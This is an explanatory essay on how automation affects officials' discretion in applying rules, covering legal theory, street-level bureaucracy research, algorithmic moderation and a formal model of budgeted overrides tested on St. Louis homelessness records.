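# Human discretion and direct action when automated systems apply the rules

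## Rules, gaps and discretion: the basic ideas

Welfare agencies, courts, employers and online platforms decide many individual cases by applying general rules. They now leave much of that work to automated decision systems, meaning software that makes, recommends or ranks decisions about people. Some of these systems apply written rules that programmers have coded. Others calculate a statistical score, such as the likelihood that a defendant will miss a court date, and the newest use language models, which can read a case file and produce a written answer. No set of rules covers every case in advance, so the people who apply rules have always needed some judgement. Scholars of law and public administration use the term "discretion" for the authority or practical room to choose between outcomes in a particular case, and they have argued for decades over how much of it officials should have.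 Automation reopens the argument because software can apply a rule without any official looking at the case.

Suppose a woman on unemployment benefit misses a nine o'clock morning appointment at a job agency, without an excuse that the rules recognise, but turns up at two that afternoon. (The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the Australian government gave nearly this example when it softened its benefit law in 2022.) Under the rule, a missed appointment stops the payment, so a literal reading would stop hers. Yet whoever wrote the rule presumably wanted claimants to keep in touch with the agency, and she did.

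Her case is a gap, meaning a case for which the rule gives no answer, an unclear answer, conflicting answers or a result its makers would reject. The clerk who deals with her is a frontline worker, meaning an official or employee who handles individual cases. The clerk makes an override by continuing the payment when the software proposes to stop it. An improvised judgement is an answer the clerk works out on the spot because no instruction or routine fits, perhaps by booking a new appointment for two o'clock and marking it as kept.

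### How gaps arise

The simplest gap is a situation the rules don't cover. For example, a benefit code may set out what happens when a claimant misses an appointment but not what happens when the agency's own booking system fails.

Legal philosophers have paid more attention to vague wording. H. L. A. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but no convention of English settles whether the word covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car, which share some features with a car and lack others. Hart said that general rules have an "open texture", meaning that they fit familiar cases without dispute but are indeterminate at the border. Rules for interpreting the word can reduce the doubt but not remove it, because those rules also use general words.

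Hart thought that better drafting could not cure this, even in principle. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not fully decided what they want. Those who banned cars chose quiet over the convenience of drivers. They had not thought of toy cars, so they never weighed quiet against children's pleasure in them, and when a toy car turns up somebody has to make that choice for the first time. A drafter can avoid the later choice by fixing a rigid definition, such as anything with wheels and a motor. This makes the rule predictable, and Hart granted that people need rules they can apply to themselves without asking an official. But the drafter then settles future cases "in the dark", including some that the rule's purpose would exempt. How much to leave open depends on the field. A flat ban on killing works with a few stated exceptions because hardly anything outweighs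 a life, but a duty to take "reasonable care" has to stay loose because the situations vary so much.

Benefit rules have borderline cases too. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement to F2014L00887* (2014), a note on excuses for missing a requirement, explained that certain circumstances count only if they "directly prevented" the person from complying. A job interview at the same time as an appointment counts, but one some hours earlier does not if the person could have attended both. The note acknowledged that deciding what counts would take some discretion. An interview across town that ended forty minutes before the appointment, for instance, fits neither example.

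Rules can also conflict. One may require a claimant to attend every appointment and another to accept every shift an employer offers. If an appointment and a shift fall at the same time, the claimant cannot obey both rules. The political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, described the regulations of American welfare departments as encyclopedic and constantly changing. Nobody could expect staff to follow more than the most basic of them, and Lipsky observed that officials can only selectively enforce rules that are so voluminous and contradictory.

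Sometimes a rule's wording is clear but applying it defeats the rule's purpose, as with the woman who came in the afternoon. Lon Fuller, a Harvard legal philosopher who debated Hart in 1958, gave the example of a military truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but whoever banned vehicles probably wasn't thinking of monuments. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) recounts that Hart thought a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertain ones, while Fuller insisted that a rule's language could never determine an outcome by itself. On Hart's view, a program could handle the core cases and pass the rest to a person. But if Fuller was right, the wording alone does not show which cases are safe to leave to the program, because a case that clearly fits the wording may still fall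 outside the rule's purpose.

Software creates another kind of gap, between a legal text and the code that is supposed to apply it. In Australia, Parliament changed "must" to "may" so that officials could choose whether to cancel a payment, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the computer system still cancelled payments as soon as an official recorded that someone had no reasonable excuse for a failure. The law itself had no gap in this case, but the system had no step at which officials could make that choice.

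### What discretion is

In a 1967 essay, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished several senses of "discretion" that people often confuse. In the weak sense, officials have discretion when they cannot apply a standard mechanically and have to use judgement. Dworkin's example was a sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced men on patrol, who has to judge which men those are and can get it wrong. In the strong sense, the standard does not settle the outcome at all, as when the sergeant may take any five men. Others can still criticise the choice as careless or malicious, but not as disobedient. Schneider (1992) notes in *Discretion and Rules* that Dworkin also recognised another weak sense, in which an official has discretion simply because nobody else has the authority to reverse the decision.

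An officer who must decide whether a claimant had a "reasonable excuse" has discretion in the weak sense. An officer who "may" cancel a payment has discretion closer to the strong sense, though courts normally expect even that choice to serve the purpose of the law that grants it.

Hart and Dworkin disagreed about which sense fits the hard cases. Hart held that when a rule doesn't clearly cover a case, the judge makes a choice that the law has left open. Dworkin replied that principles of justice and fairness still bind the judge in such cases, so the judge must find the right answer, however hard that is. If Hart was right, two officials who reach opposite decisions about the woman at the job agency may both have acted lawfully. On Dworkin's view, one of them has made a mistake, and she has a claim to have it corrected.

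Schneider, a law professor, doubts that anyone really chooses between rules and discretion. Broad rules are bound to be incomplete or ambiguous, and unfair to some people. Letting officials use their judgement in hard cases eases these problems, but it weakens the advantages of having rules and creates a risk of abuse. Legal systems therefore combine the two, and lawyers have to work out the right mixture for each field of law.

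Besides the discretion that the law grants, officials have some that exists only in practice. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, quotes the sociologist Keith Hawkins as saying that discretion "may be formally granted, or it may be assumed". A clerk with no authority to excuse lateness may still be able to record a two o'clock arrival as nine o'clock if nobody checks. Hupe cites earlier research which observed that workers are under less pressure to comply when they know that their superiors find it difficult or costly to see how they behave.

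Tighter rules do not necessarily remove this practical room for discretion. Petersen, Christensen and Hildebrandt (2020), in *The Role of Discretion in the Age of Automation*, report earlier work that distinguished formal discretion, which the rules allow, from informal discretion, which lies outside them. That work concluded that more precise policies could reduce formal discretion but could not change the conditions that permit informal discretion. The reverse also happens. The Australian officials had gained a legal power to spare people but had no practical way to use it. Finding out whether discretion has survived automation therefore requires checking separately what the law allows and what officials can do in practice.

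### Lipsky's frontline workers

Lipsky built a theory of government on this practical discretion. He used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and others who deal with the public directly and have wide say over benefits and penalties. They have far more cases than time. A teacher should respond to each child but in practice has to manage a class, and police officers could not make an arrest for every offence they see. Workers therefore develop routines and shortcuts for sorting people. Their superiors tolerate many of these because they want results and cannot watch every encounter. Together, the routines become the policy that people experience, whatever the legislature wrote. Lipsky argued that public policy is made in "crowded offices and daily encounters" as well as in parliaments.

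Managers have always tried to reduce this discretion, and Lipsky gave three reasons why it survives. First, many situations are too complicated to script. An officer, for example, cannot carry written instructions for every hostile encounter. Second, the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Third, discretion supports the legitimacy of the service, because it gives workers self-respect and lets clients believe that the worker can help them. Better software weakens the first reason more than the other two, which concern what people want from an official. Lipsky acknowledged that the theory has limits, since some frontline jobs, such as processing gun permits, involve little discretion.

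Lipsky's book argues that, at best, the workers find ways of processing people in bulk that are more or less fair, and at worst they fall into favouritism and stereotyping. In one of its examples, prison guards filed damaging reports on inmates for "silent insolence", which could mean a look that a guard disliked. Lotta, Nieto Morales and Peeters (2024) describe how the same discretion lets staff help some people and turn others away in countries where public services lack money and clear guidelines. Staff there improvise practical solutions and buy essential materials with their own money, but they also ration care, and desk clerks favour some clients and send away others who lack the right documents.

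Some governments have acted on this central argument for limiting discretion. Denmark's government agreed in 2018 to simplify new legislation so that computers could process cases. According to Petersen and colleagues, drafters were to replace "subjective" criteria with "objective" ones and word the law to require less discretion wherever they could. Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to machines. Agencies have since automated many such decisions, so the practical question is now where in the process a person can still intervene.

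### Where a person can step in

Under decision support, the software recommends and a person formally decides. The software recommends stopping the woman's payment, but nothing happens until the clerk confirms it. The woman can explain herself to the clerk before then, and the clerk can refuse to stop the payment.

Other agencies let the system's decision take effect unless someone overrides it, so the payment stops at midnight if nobody acts. The clerk may have the same legal power as under decision support, but now has to notice the case and find time for it before the deadline. The length of the delay before the decision takes effect also matters to the claimant. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that automatic suspensions of payment undermined job seekers' ability to challenge penalties. It recommended reviewing the process, ideally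 to give people five days to get back in touch or offer a valid reason before the money stops.

Under full automation, the decision takes effect without a person considering the case. People can intervene only before or after the decision. Designers can write in an exception for same-day attendance before the woman misses an appointment. Designer discretion refers to the choices about individual outcomes that people make in advance, when they specify, build or configure a system. After the decision, an official can restore the payment if the woman asks and can manage without the money in the meantime.

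One procedure can combine these arrangements. In the Australian scheme, an official judged whether the job seeker had an excuse, and the computer then cancelled the payment automatically. Although a person took part in every case, nobody considered whether cancellation was the right response.

### Acting without asking

The woman can appeal to a more senior official or a tribunal to replace the decision, complain to an ombudsman, or sue. In each case, someone else decides. Direct action means acting on an outcome oneself, alone or with others, instead of asking the decision-maker to change it. Claimants might jointly refuse to attend the appointments, or neighbours might pool money to cover the lost payment. Staff can also take direct action, for instance by refusing as a group to record late arrivals as failures. A protest is direct action if it changes what happens, as when a sit-in keeps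 an office from processing cancellations that day, but a petition is only a request.

Lipsky explained why people who depend on an agency hesitate to do any of this. A client who loudly demands her rights risks antagonising the worker, and one who organises others risks being seen as a troublemaker who deserves no favours. Software that does not penalise clients for protesting might lower that risk, but it might also remove the person they could persuade or embarrass.

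Three questions follow for any institution that applies its rules through software. Does anyone inside it still have room, in law and in practice, to use judgement when a case falls into a gap? Can the people affected still act for themselves, and does doing so change anything? And who is accountable, meaning who must explain the decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences? Accountability can be hard to establish when the woman's payment stops, because the clerk can point to the screen, the programmer to the specification and the department to the statute.

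## What theory predicts: discretion removed, moved or kept

When a clerk points to the screen to explain a decision, other people have already made the choices behind it. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) gave the best-known account of how those choices moved away from the clerk. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, they studied how the Netherlands awarded student grants and collected traffic fines, and described three stages that large agencies go through as they computerise.

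### From the street to the screen to the system

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the computer does | Stores data | Assesses cases and moves them along | Makes, carries out and communicates decisions |
| What people do in individual cases | Everything | Part of the work | Nothing, unless someone objects |
| Staff at the core of the agency | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
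| Discretion the law leaves to staff | Ample | Little | None |

The student grants show the whole sequence. Before the mid-1960s, officials decided which applicants were gifted and poor enough to deserve a grant, and how much to pay them. Most officials knew their students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

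The first computers only stored information and printed decisions. But automating one step forced the agency to standardise the step before it. Printed decisions needed a template with a fixed list of categories. The agency then knew exactly which facts to collect, so it could put the questions on a form. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision and the official pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials. The computer decided alone, and a person looked at the case only if the student lodged an objection. After another reorganisation around 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, and the typists' jobs began to disappear too.

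Bovens and Zouridis use "screen-level" both for the official who worked under decision support and could still reject a proposal, and for the clerk who typed in forms under full automation and had no proposal to reject. The difference matters to a student with unusual circumstances.

Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give a warning instead of a ticket, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could weigh the circumstances. That year the government moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a large information system. Cameras photographed number plates, and a new collection agency's computers sent out fixed fines. Drivers could still appeal to the prosecutor, but few did.

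Bovens and Zouridis did not expect every public service to change in this way. The change comes most easily where the law has an "if this, then that" structure, where one central agency handles thousands of similar cases, and where managers who want efficiency back the lawyers and system designers. They left open whether anything similar would happen in teaching, nursing or policing.

They did not conclude that discretion had vanished, either. Statutes contain vague terms, and someone who turns a statute into code has to make them precise. The designers of the student grant system, for instance, had to decide how the rules on travel expenses worked, and an administrative court rejected their reading. This designer discretion differs from an official's in scale. An official who misread the travel rules would have affected only the students whose cases they handled, but the same misreading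 in code affects every student the rule covers, and there is no colleague whose different reading would expose the mistake.

Bovens and Zouridis therefore regarded building such systems as a form of legislation. They wanted parliament to check how designers translate law into code, and agencies to publish their decision trees. They also wanted hardship clauses, which let people raise circumstances that the algorithm does not take into account.

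### Who the designers turned out to be

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, returned to agencies of this kind and found that automation had advanced further. Computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014, and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns people submitted each year. Civil servants handled the rest. In child benefit, these were cases the system had flagged as a possible fraud risk, or families with ties abroad for whom the databases held too little information.

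By then the agencies' computers were also supplying each other with facts. When parents register a birth with their municipality, the system prepares an application for child benefit, and the decision on that benefit prompts another body's computers to prepare an application for a means-tested supplement. A mistake at the start can therefore affect later decisions. It is hard to correct because the systems van Eck studied could not delete the code for a decision that an official had withdrawn, so staff could only add a note that the code was wrong. An official at the end of the chain may have full legal power to use judgement but still be relying on a fact that another agency's software got wrong.

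The designers had changed as well. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of software developers worked in a separate building, thought up their own improvements and proposed them to management. Elsewhere, data analysts searched the records for patterns and used them to suggest, for example, which tax returns to check. Ministers and senior managers still had to approve these proposals, so formal authority had not moved.

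In both the child benefit and the income tax systems, even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the old software around them. This fits poorly with the idea that power now lies with designers. If nobody can find a rule, nobody is exercising judgement over it, and a programmer who left years ago may have made the choice behind it.

Zouridis and colleagues accepted that staff kept some discretion. Staff could influence a result through the information they entered, and they handled the cases the system turned away, although an algorithm chose those cases. The three scholars expected discretion over individual decisions to disappear eventually, at different speeds in different places. They limited their analysis to large agencies that process cases in bulk and made no claim about social work, schools or courts.

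### Curtailment and enablement

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, Aurélien Buffat (2015) used the term "curtailment thesis" for the view that technology reduces or abolishes frontline discretion. He contrasted it with an "enablement thesis", the view that technology gives frontline workers and citizens additional resources for action. An official who can call up a claimant's whole payment history may notice a reason for leniency that would have been hard to find in a paper file, and a claimant who can read the rules online is better able to argue their case. Both theses can be true of the same system if its forms rule out some choices while its database gives officials useful information for making others.

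In *Digital Discretion*, Busch and Henriksen (2018) used the title phrase to mean computerised routines and analyses that influence or replace human judgement. They reviewed 44 articles and suggested that digital discretion can strengthen ethical and democratic values, such as impartiality and obedience to the law, while weakening professional and relational ones, such as the quality of decisions and attention to the individual. They based this on few empirical studies, which often disagreed.

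Their review, which Busch (2019) reprinted in *Digital Discretion Acceptance and Impact in Street-Level Bureaucracy*, contains evidence for both theses. Wenger and Wilkins found that when people claimed unemployment benefit by telephone instead of in person, more women received it and nothing changed for men. Curtailing discretion made the outcome fairer in this case because biased officials no longer met the claimants. Another study found that staff gained discretion in cases involving a lot of data because the software could not handle the complexity.

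Busch and Henriksen listed ten conditions that help to explain such differences, including how the rules are worded, how strong the profession is, how serious the consequences are and how much a decision depends on talking with the client. All four of these make software suitable for issuing a fixed speeding fine, but hardly any make it suitable for telling a child which parent she will live with, which some judges have to do.

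A Swedish case gives the enablement thesis some support in an agency that uses more than databases. Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people, was the first municipality in Sweden to automate decisions on social assistance. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022), in an article also called *Digital Discretion*, found that digitalisation had a mainly positive effect on how civil servants there used their discretion. They interviewed local politicians, managers and two caseworkers, but no claimants.

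If Bovens and Zouridis are right, overrides should become rare as agencies automate, and officials who want to help should have no way to do so. Disputes should increasingly be about the code, and a misreading of the law should produce the same error in thousands of files. They added in a note that the screen-level stage might be the worst of the three. Earlier research on expert systems had found most errors where the software gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. If that pattern holds, mistakes should be most common where a person and a program share the decision.

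The enablement thesis implies that staff continue to depart from the software's output and that the information it gives them improves their choices. The thesis would be doubtful if well-informed officials with full legal authority approved whatever the software proposed.

Other researchers expect no general trend. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, a review covering several sectors, attributes the differences between sectors to how each structured its decisions before automation. If so, tax offices should lose discretion sooner than social work does. This is plausible, but with ten conditions to choose from, a researcher can explain almost any result afterwards. The claim can be tested only if researchers specify in advance which condition will matter.

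The curtailment thesis has had one test of this more demanding kind. In *Automation and discretion*, de Boer and Raaphorst (2021) expected automated decision support to make inspectors feel they had less discretion, and this feeling to make them stricter and less responsive to circumstances. They surveyed 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. Those who worked with automation did feel they had less discretion, and they were more legalistic. But they also paid more attention to the opinions of others, such as fellow inspectors, and their reduced sense of discretion did not account for either effect. In a literature review, *Automating street-level discretion*, Northcott (2025) still considered it unclear how far digitalisation influences frontline workers' discretion.

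### Whether the boundary can move in time

Bovens and Zouridis wrote about software that follows written rules, in which a designer chose each branch. Other software learns its rule from examples. In *Street-Level Algorithms*, Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) asked what such software does with a case its rule does not cover, and they based their answer on the order of events.

Suppose a platform trains a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on thousands of photos that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden. The program learns a decision boundary from them, which works like a line between allowed and forbidden photos. A human moderator who has read the policy also has a boundary in mind, though a vaguer one. The classifier and the moderator mostly agree on ordinary photos.

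Then a photo arrives that is unlike any the moderator or the classifier has handled. The moderator can notice that it is new, think about what the policy is for, and redraw the boundary before deciding. The decision also shapes how the moderator treats the next photo of that kind. The classifier places the photo on one side of its existing boundary, possibly with high confidence, and the platform acts on the result. That boundary can move only after someone has appealed or complained and engineers have retrained the program. Until then, the platform keeps applying the old boundary, sometimes in hundreds of thousands of cases.

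Alkhatib and Bernstein illustrate this with Facebook's ban on nudity. In 2008 mothers protested because the company had acted against photos of them breastfeeding. Facebook changed its policy to allow such photos, and its moderators then had to decide whether a photo showed breastfeeding if the baby was not eating, or if an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. They worked out where the boundary should lie by debating what each answer would imply and what reason could justify it. The algorithms that Facebook later used to detect nudity removed several of the same kinds of photo, in line with their training.

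The example is less one-sided than it looks, because the mothers had to protest before Facebook changed anything. The human organisation also corrected itself only after it had done harm. People could reconsider before deciding, but a moderator who is short of time or afraid of a supervisor may not do so. The theory is strongest as a claim about what each kind of decision-maker can do.

Alkhatib and Bernstein give two reasons why more training data would not solve the problem. The first is that the world changes after the data is collected. YouTube's software withheld advertising income from videos with words like "transgender" in the title, but the same videos earned money normally when creators removed only those words. The software had been trained on data from before people spoke so publicly about their gender. The second reason is that some combinations of circumstances are so rare that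 a dataset a hundred times larger might contain only one more instance.

Sending doubtful cases to a person also has limited benefit, because it works only when the program reports low confidence. A program can report high confidence in a wrong decision because nothing in its training marks the case as different. Alkhatib and Bernstein therefore put more weight on appeals. They suggest showing people the past cases that the software treated as similar to theirs, so that they can explain why the comparison fails.

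Their argument concerned classifiers with a boundary fixed in advance, so it may not hold for language models. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a moderation model that receives an instruction, the written policy and the post, and uses them to estimate the probability that the post breaks the policy. The model writes out its reasoning before it gives a label, and the operator sets the probability above which a post counts as a violation. Changing the policy text can therefore change the next decision without retraining, and the model could at least take the policy's purpose into account before it labels the post.

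This answers only part of the objection, because reading a rule afresh for each case still differs from recognising that the rule's makers never thought of the case. A moderator also remembers a hard decision and builds on it, whereas a model with fixed parameters retains nothing from one case to the next unless someone stores the decision or adds it to the instructions. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a system that stores decisions. It finds past posts that resemble the new one and combines their labels, so moderators can change policy by changing the precedents. That should make revision faster, but a case without close precedents remains as hard as before.

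Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) go further in *Read and Ignore*, arguing that agents built on language models exercise discretion themselves. An agent told to "have a look at the proposals" for a city budget has to decide what the request calls for, much as a caseworker would, but without a caseworker's professional norms, accountability or local knowledge. How well language models do this is an empirical question.

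Designer discretion also remains with these models. Companies commonly train them using annotators, who judge which of several answers is best under stated principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) reports that the principles often conflict or fail to favour any answer, so annotators must use their own judgement. It also reports that annotators often disagree with the principles even when these all favour the same answer. Courts have ways to structure and limit judges' discretion, but the paper finds no comparable safeguards for annotators, whose choices influence how a model treats people unknown to them.

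### Noise against individual justice

Whether any of this is a loss depends on what discretion is worth. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguished two kinds of error in judgement, and discretion leaves room for both. Bias is error that runs in one direction, as when officials give girls smaller grants. Noise is unwanted variation, as when two officials give different grants to students in the same position.

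Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, applied the argument to government agencies. Algorithms rely on statistical predictors instead of mental shortcuts, so they can counteract or even eliminate cognitive biases. Sunstein conceded that they can also perpetuate discrimination, through either their input data or the outcome they predict. But he thought well-constructed algorithms held great promise for countering it.

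In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), the legal scholars Coglianese and Lai argued that human decision-making is itself a kind of algorithm, prone to fatigue, memory lapses and racial bias, and far from transparent. They concluded that officials should ask whether a person or a digital system works better for a particular task. In a shorter essay, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), they argued that nobody needs to guarantee a perfect digital system, since the existing process is imperfect too.

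Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends individual justice, a value that this comparison can leave out. In Binns's sense, it requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this value, because a statistical score is by construction a generalisation from other people. The argument does not depend on people being more accurate, so a claimant might accept that the software makes fewer errors than the clerk and still object that nobody considered her reasons.

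The missing road sign is a hard case for those who want less noise. Dutch prosecutors used to be able to reduce a speeding fine if the driver could show convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis report that the automated system ended these reductions, because the new law did not allow them and the agency had no means of making them. Every driver caught on such a road then received the same fine, which eliminated the noise, but the agency disregarded a relevant fact, the missing sign, in every case.

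An error that affects everyone alike is a bias as *Noise* defines it, and the remedy is to improve the rule. The government could write an exception for missing signs, which would help every driver, including those who would never have thought to complain. That is arguably better than relying on a sympathetic prosecutor. But someone first has to learn that the sign is missing, and the rule will not cover the next unforeseen fact either. The remedy therefore needs a person who can hear about such facts and has the authority to act on them, at least until the rule is updated.

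The old student grants are an equal problem for those who defend human discretion. The officials knew their applicants and looked at each one's situation, as individual justice seems to require, yet they gave a girl less money because she could sew. A defender of Binns can answer that the official applied a generalisation about girls and never judged her on her merits. That answer is harder to give for the student who came by car, because the head of department had noticed a fact about that particular student. If nobody asked whose car it was, the student received individual attention without a fair hearing. Individual justice therefore needs more than a human decision-maker, because the official also has to listen and give reasons that someone else can check.

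Bail is the strongest example in favour of algorithms. The Blog of the APA's *the use of algorithms in society* (2023) describes research by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared an algorithm with the judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Alkhatib and Bernstein cite an estimate that such tools could reduce jailing by 40% with no change in crime, though they also cite evidence that bail tools recommended against release disproportionately often for black men. It is difficult to insist that bail cases be judged without generalising, because the judge has to predict whether the defendant will flee or commit a crime, and can hardly do that without drawing on experience of other defendants. If both the judge and the software generalise, the defendant has good reason to prefer whichever does it more accurately and with less prejudice, provided there is some way to raise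 a fact that neither has considered.

Many decisions in a benefit office are judgements about what a claimant has done, not predictions. When a claimant turns up at two o'clock instead of nine, the clerk has to decide whether that was good enough, and can learn little about that from how other claimants behave. A court can count how many released defendants return for trial, but no similar count would show whether the claimant deserved to keep her payment. An agency that wanted to compare its clerks with its software would therefore first have to decide what counts as a correct answer.

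## A mathematical model of when to use a limited number of exceptions

Officials who may override a recommendation often cannot do so every time they want to. A caseworker who gives one homeless family a better place than the rules suggest has one fewer such place for the next family, and a supervisor may object to too many exceptions. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) treat overrides as limited in number and work out when a caseworker should use them. Earlier formal models weighed the advantages and disadvantages of using discretion at a single moment. This model adds that an override used today is not available tomorrow, and it defines the correct decision as the one that adds most to people's total welfare.

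### When to spend an override

In each period of the model, two households arrive and the caseworker has one place to give. The default, which could be a written rule or software, gives the place to the worse-off household. The caseworker can see how much the place would improve each household's welfare. If it would help the better-off household more, overriding the default produces a gain, Δ, equal to the difference between the two improvements. For example, if the place would improve the worse-off household's welfare by 3 and the other's by 8, Δ is 5. If it would help the worse-off household more, the default is already right and Δ is zero. The improvements do not depend on how badly off the households are, so each case arises half the time.

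The caseworker has K overrides for T periods, and any left at the end are worthless. Let W(t, k) be the extra welfare the caseworker can expect from having k overrides with t periods left, compared with always following the default. Saving the override keeps k overrides for the remaining t − 1 periods, which is worth W(t − 1, k). Using it brings Δ now and leaves k − 1 overrides for later. A caseworker who always takes the better option can expect

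W(t, k) = the average of max{ W(t − 1, k), Δ + W(t − 1, k − 1) }

over all the values that Δ might take. W is zero when no periods or no overrides remain. Each value depends on the values for one period fewer, so the calculation starts at the end and works backwards.

The decision rule comes from comparing the two options. The caseworker should override only when

Δ ≥ W(t − 1, k) − W(t − 1, k − 1).

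The right-hand side is the value of keeping the override, which is the threshold for using it. This threshold falls as time runs out. It is zero when the caseworker has at least as many overrides as periods left, so they should then use an override whenever it produces a gain.

### Two periods and one override

Suppose that T = 2 and K = 1, and that improvements follow an exponential distribution with mean s, so larger improvements are rarer.

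1. **The last period.** The caseworker has nothing to save for and overrides whenever Δ is positive. That happens half the time, and a positive Δ averages s, because the positive difference between two such improvements follows the same exponential distribution. An override kept for the last period is therefore worth ½ × s = 0.5s, which is the threshold in the first period.
2. **The chance of overriding in the first period.** A positive gain reaches some level x with probability e^(−x/s). The chance that a gain exists and reaches 0.5s is ½ × e^(−0.5), or about 30%.
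3. **The expected gain.** Exponential gains that reach 0.5s average a further s beyond it, or 1.5s in all. The caseworker gets this 30.3% of the time and otherwise keeps an override worth 0.5s. The total is 0.303 × 1.5s + 0.697 × 0.5s, or about 0.80s.

A caseworker who uses the override at the first opportunity has a one-half chance of using it before the last period, with an average gain of s. Otherwise, the caseworker carries it into the last period, where the average gain is 0.5s. The overall average gain is ½ × s + ½ × 0.5s = 0.75s.

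| What the caseworker has or does | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 |
| One override, used at the first opportunity | 0.75s |
| One override, used by the threshold rule | 0.80s |
| One override, knowing both gains in advance | 0.88s |
| Two overrides | 1.00s |

In this example, good timing adds little. Having one override instead of none adds far more, and a second override adds more than perfect foresight would.

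If s rises from one month of stable housing to ten, the threshold rises from half a month to five months. The chance of reaching it is ½ × e^(−5/10), which is the same 30%, so the caseworker overrides no more often than before. The expected gain rises from about 0.8 months to 8.

### Why the shape of the gains matters and their size does not

Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides. The theorem applies when every improvement has the form a + sX, where X fixes the shape of the distribution, s stretches it and a adds the same amount to every household's improvement. The constant a cancels because Δ is the difference between two improvements. The scale s cancels too. In the last period, the value of an override is proportional to s. The threshold one period earlier is a difference between such values, so it is also proportional to s, and the same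 reasoning applies to each earlier period. Stretching the distribution tenfold therefore multiplies every gain and every threshold by ten, so the same cases clear the threshold.

The override rate changes with the shape of the distribution of gains, especially with how often very large gains occur. Suppose most exceptions would make a household slightly more comfortable, but one in a few hundred would get someone away from a violent partner. A caseworker who has used the last override on a small comfort cannot help when that case arrives, so it is better to wait. If all the gains are about the same size, waiting is unlikely to bring a case with a much larger one.

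In one comparison, the researchers kept the average improvement at 1 and varied how heavy the distribution's tail was, meaning how much of the distribution lay in rare, large values. With a lighter tail, the first-period threshold was 0.37 and the caseworker overrode 33% of the time. With a heavier tail, the threshold was 0.58 and the rate was 28%. A first-period gain of 0.5 would therefore justify an override with the lighter tail but not with the heavier one. The contrast was sharper with five overrides for twenty periods. A caseworker with very heavy-tailed gains saved most overrides for the final periods, while one with thin-tailed gains used them at a nearly constant rate. The researchers proved only that size is irrelevant, and the evidence linking heavy tails to waiting comes from numerical examples like these.

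### Homelessness services in St. Louis

The researchers compared the model with records from St. Louis, Missouri, where caseworkers placed homeless households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more intensive support. *Discretionary Trees*, their earlier study of these records (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023), covered 12,715 households that 75 agencies served between 2007 and 2014. Some of those households received rapid rehousing or help to avoid homelessness instead. The newer study covers 2008 to 2014 and includes only households placed in emergency shelters or transitional housing.

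Caseworkers in those years had no formula for deciding whom to prioritize, so the records contain no default to compare their decisions with. The researchers inferred one by training short decision trees, which predict a placement from the answers to at most four questions about a household. One branch predicted transitional housing for a household headed by a man with a monthly income of at most $666.50, if he had called the homelessness hotline before or was under 23. The researchers treated these predictions as the caseworkers' routine and counted every departure from them as an override. The earlier study found 688 upgrades, in which the tree predicted a shelter and the household got transitional housing, and 749 downgrades, in which the reverse happened.

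Some of these "overrides" may be cases where the tree got the routine wrong. Nobody recorded the routine at the time, so the researchers cannot say how many. The main results held when they repeated the analysis with simpler and more complex trees. About 21% of placements departed from the original trees, and 19% still departed from a much more flexible model, so the trees' short length does not explain most of the departures. The departures could still reflect good judgement, favouritism or facts that nobody entered in the database. In the earlier study, Pokharel and colleagues found that caseworkers mostly departed from routine for less vulnerable households, and that upgrades went to households with above-average estimated benefits.

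In the newer study, Pokharel and colleagues also examined when overrides happened. If the scarcity of places limits overrides into transitional housing, these overrides should become more common when places become free. The researchers estimated the availability of places from the number of households that had left each kind of accommodation in the previous week. When departures from transitional housing were one standard deviation higher (4.4 households), the odds of a downgrade were 19% lower. The odds of an upgrade were 10% higher, though that result could be due to chance. When departures from shelters were one standard deviation higher (5.7 households), the odds of a downgrade were 16% higher and those of an upgrade 16% lower. Availability was associated with the direction of overrides but hardly at all with their overall number. The researchers treat this pattern as a consistency check,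 because any theory in which discretion responds to scarcity would predict it.

The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 24% lower at weekends. They were high in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, and significantly lower in November, December and June. This pattern resembles that of a caseworker with thin-tailed gains who uses a weekly or yearly budget of exceptions early.

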